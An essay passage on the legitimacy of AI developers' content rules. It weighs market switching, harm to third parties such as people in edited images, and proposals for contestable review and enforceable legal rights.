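Some people may object that a private company has no right to set even well-placed limits. OpenAI sets rules for a product that hundreds of millions of people use, and nobody elected it. One of its stated goals is to protect itself from legal and reputational harm. That goal can lead to good rules, since companies often get into trouble by hurting people. It can also lead a company to prohibit anything that might embarrass it, or to overlook a harm that attracts no attention.

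Kirk and colleagues point out that a limit in a widely used model affects every application built on it. If three developers supply most of the models and all three block their models from writing about a subject, a small business can't easily offer a product that will.

One reply is that users can switch assistants. OpenAI gives business customers broad freedom, trusting that those with overly restrictive rules will be less competitive in an open market. If a recipe app's assistant refuses to discuss wine, its users can find another. This reply is reasonable when the limit is too strict, users notice it and they have real alternatives. It is weaker for an employee whose company chose the assistant, or for someone who can't transfer years of saved history to a new one.

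Switching companies doesn't help third parties. The woman in an edited photograph can't protect herself by closing an account, because the man who requested the picture will keep his. Competition can even work against her, because a company that refuses to make such pictures will lose business to one that allows them.

Other customers may leave the second company, which could outweigh its gains. But they have to know what it allows and care enough to switch. App stores and hosting companies can also put pressure on it. Kirk and colleagues compare model providers to these businesses, which can influence an online platform by threatening to restrict or ban it. Such pressure is still private rule-making, by companies that the woman has even less connection with.

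A developer has to choose some behaviour, since allowing everything is also a choice, but this doesn't show that it should choose alone. Gârbacea argues that transparent deliberation and contestable processes can make the limits legitimate, much as legal systems set rules for people with different values. A company that only publishes its rules and invites comments offers much less than a legal system does. A person who challenges a decision in court is entitled to a ruling with reasons from somebody other than her opponent, and can usually appeal.

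How much justification a limit needs depends on who can change it. A default against swearing needs little because any user can change it, while a root rule needs far more because no user or business can. A decision to leave something unrestricted needs just as much if the people it affects have no setting to change. A developer could accept complaints from these people even if they have no account, have someone outside the company review disputed cases, and publish the reasons for each decision. If the developer won't act, the people affected need rights they can enforce without its cooperation, such as the right to go to court under the EU's ban on nudification systems.
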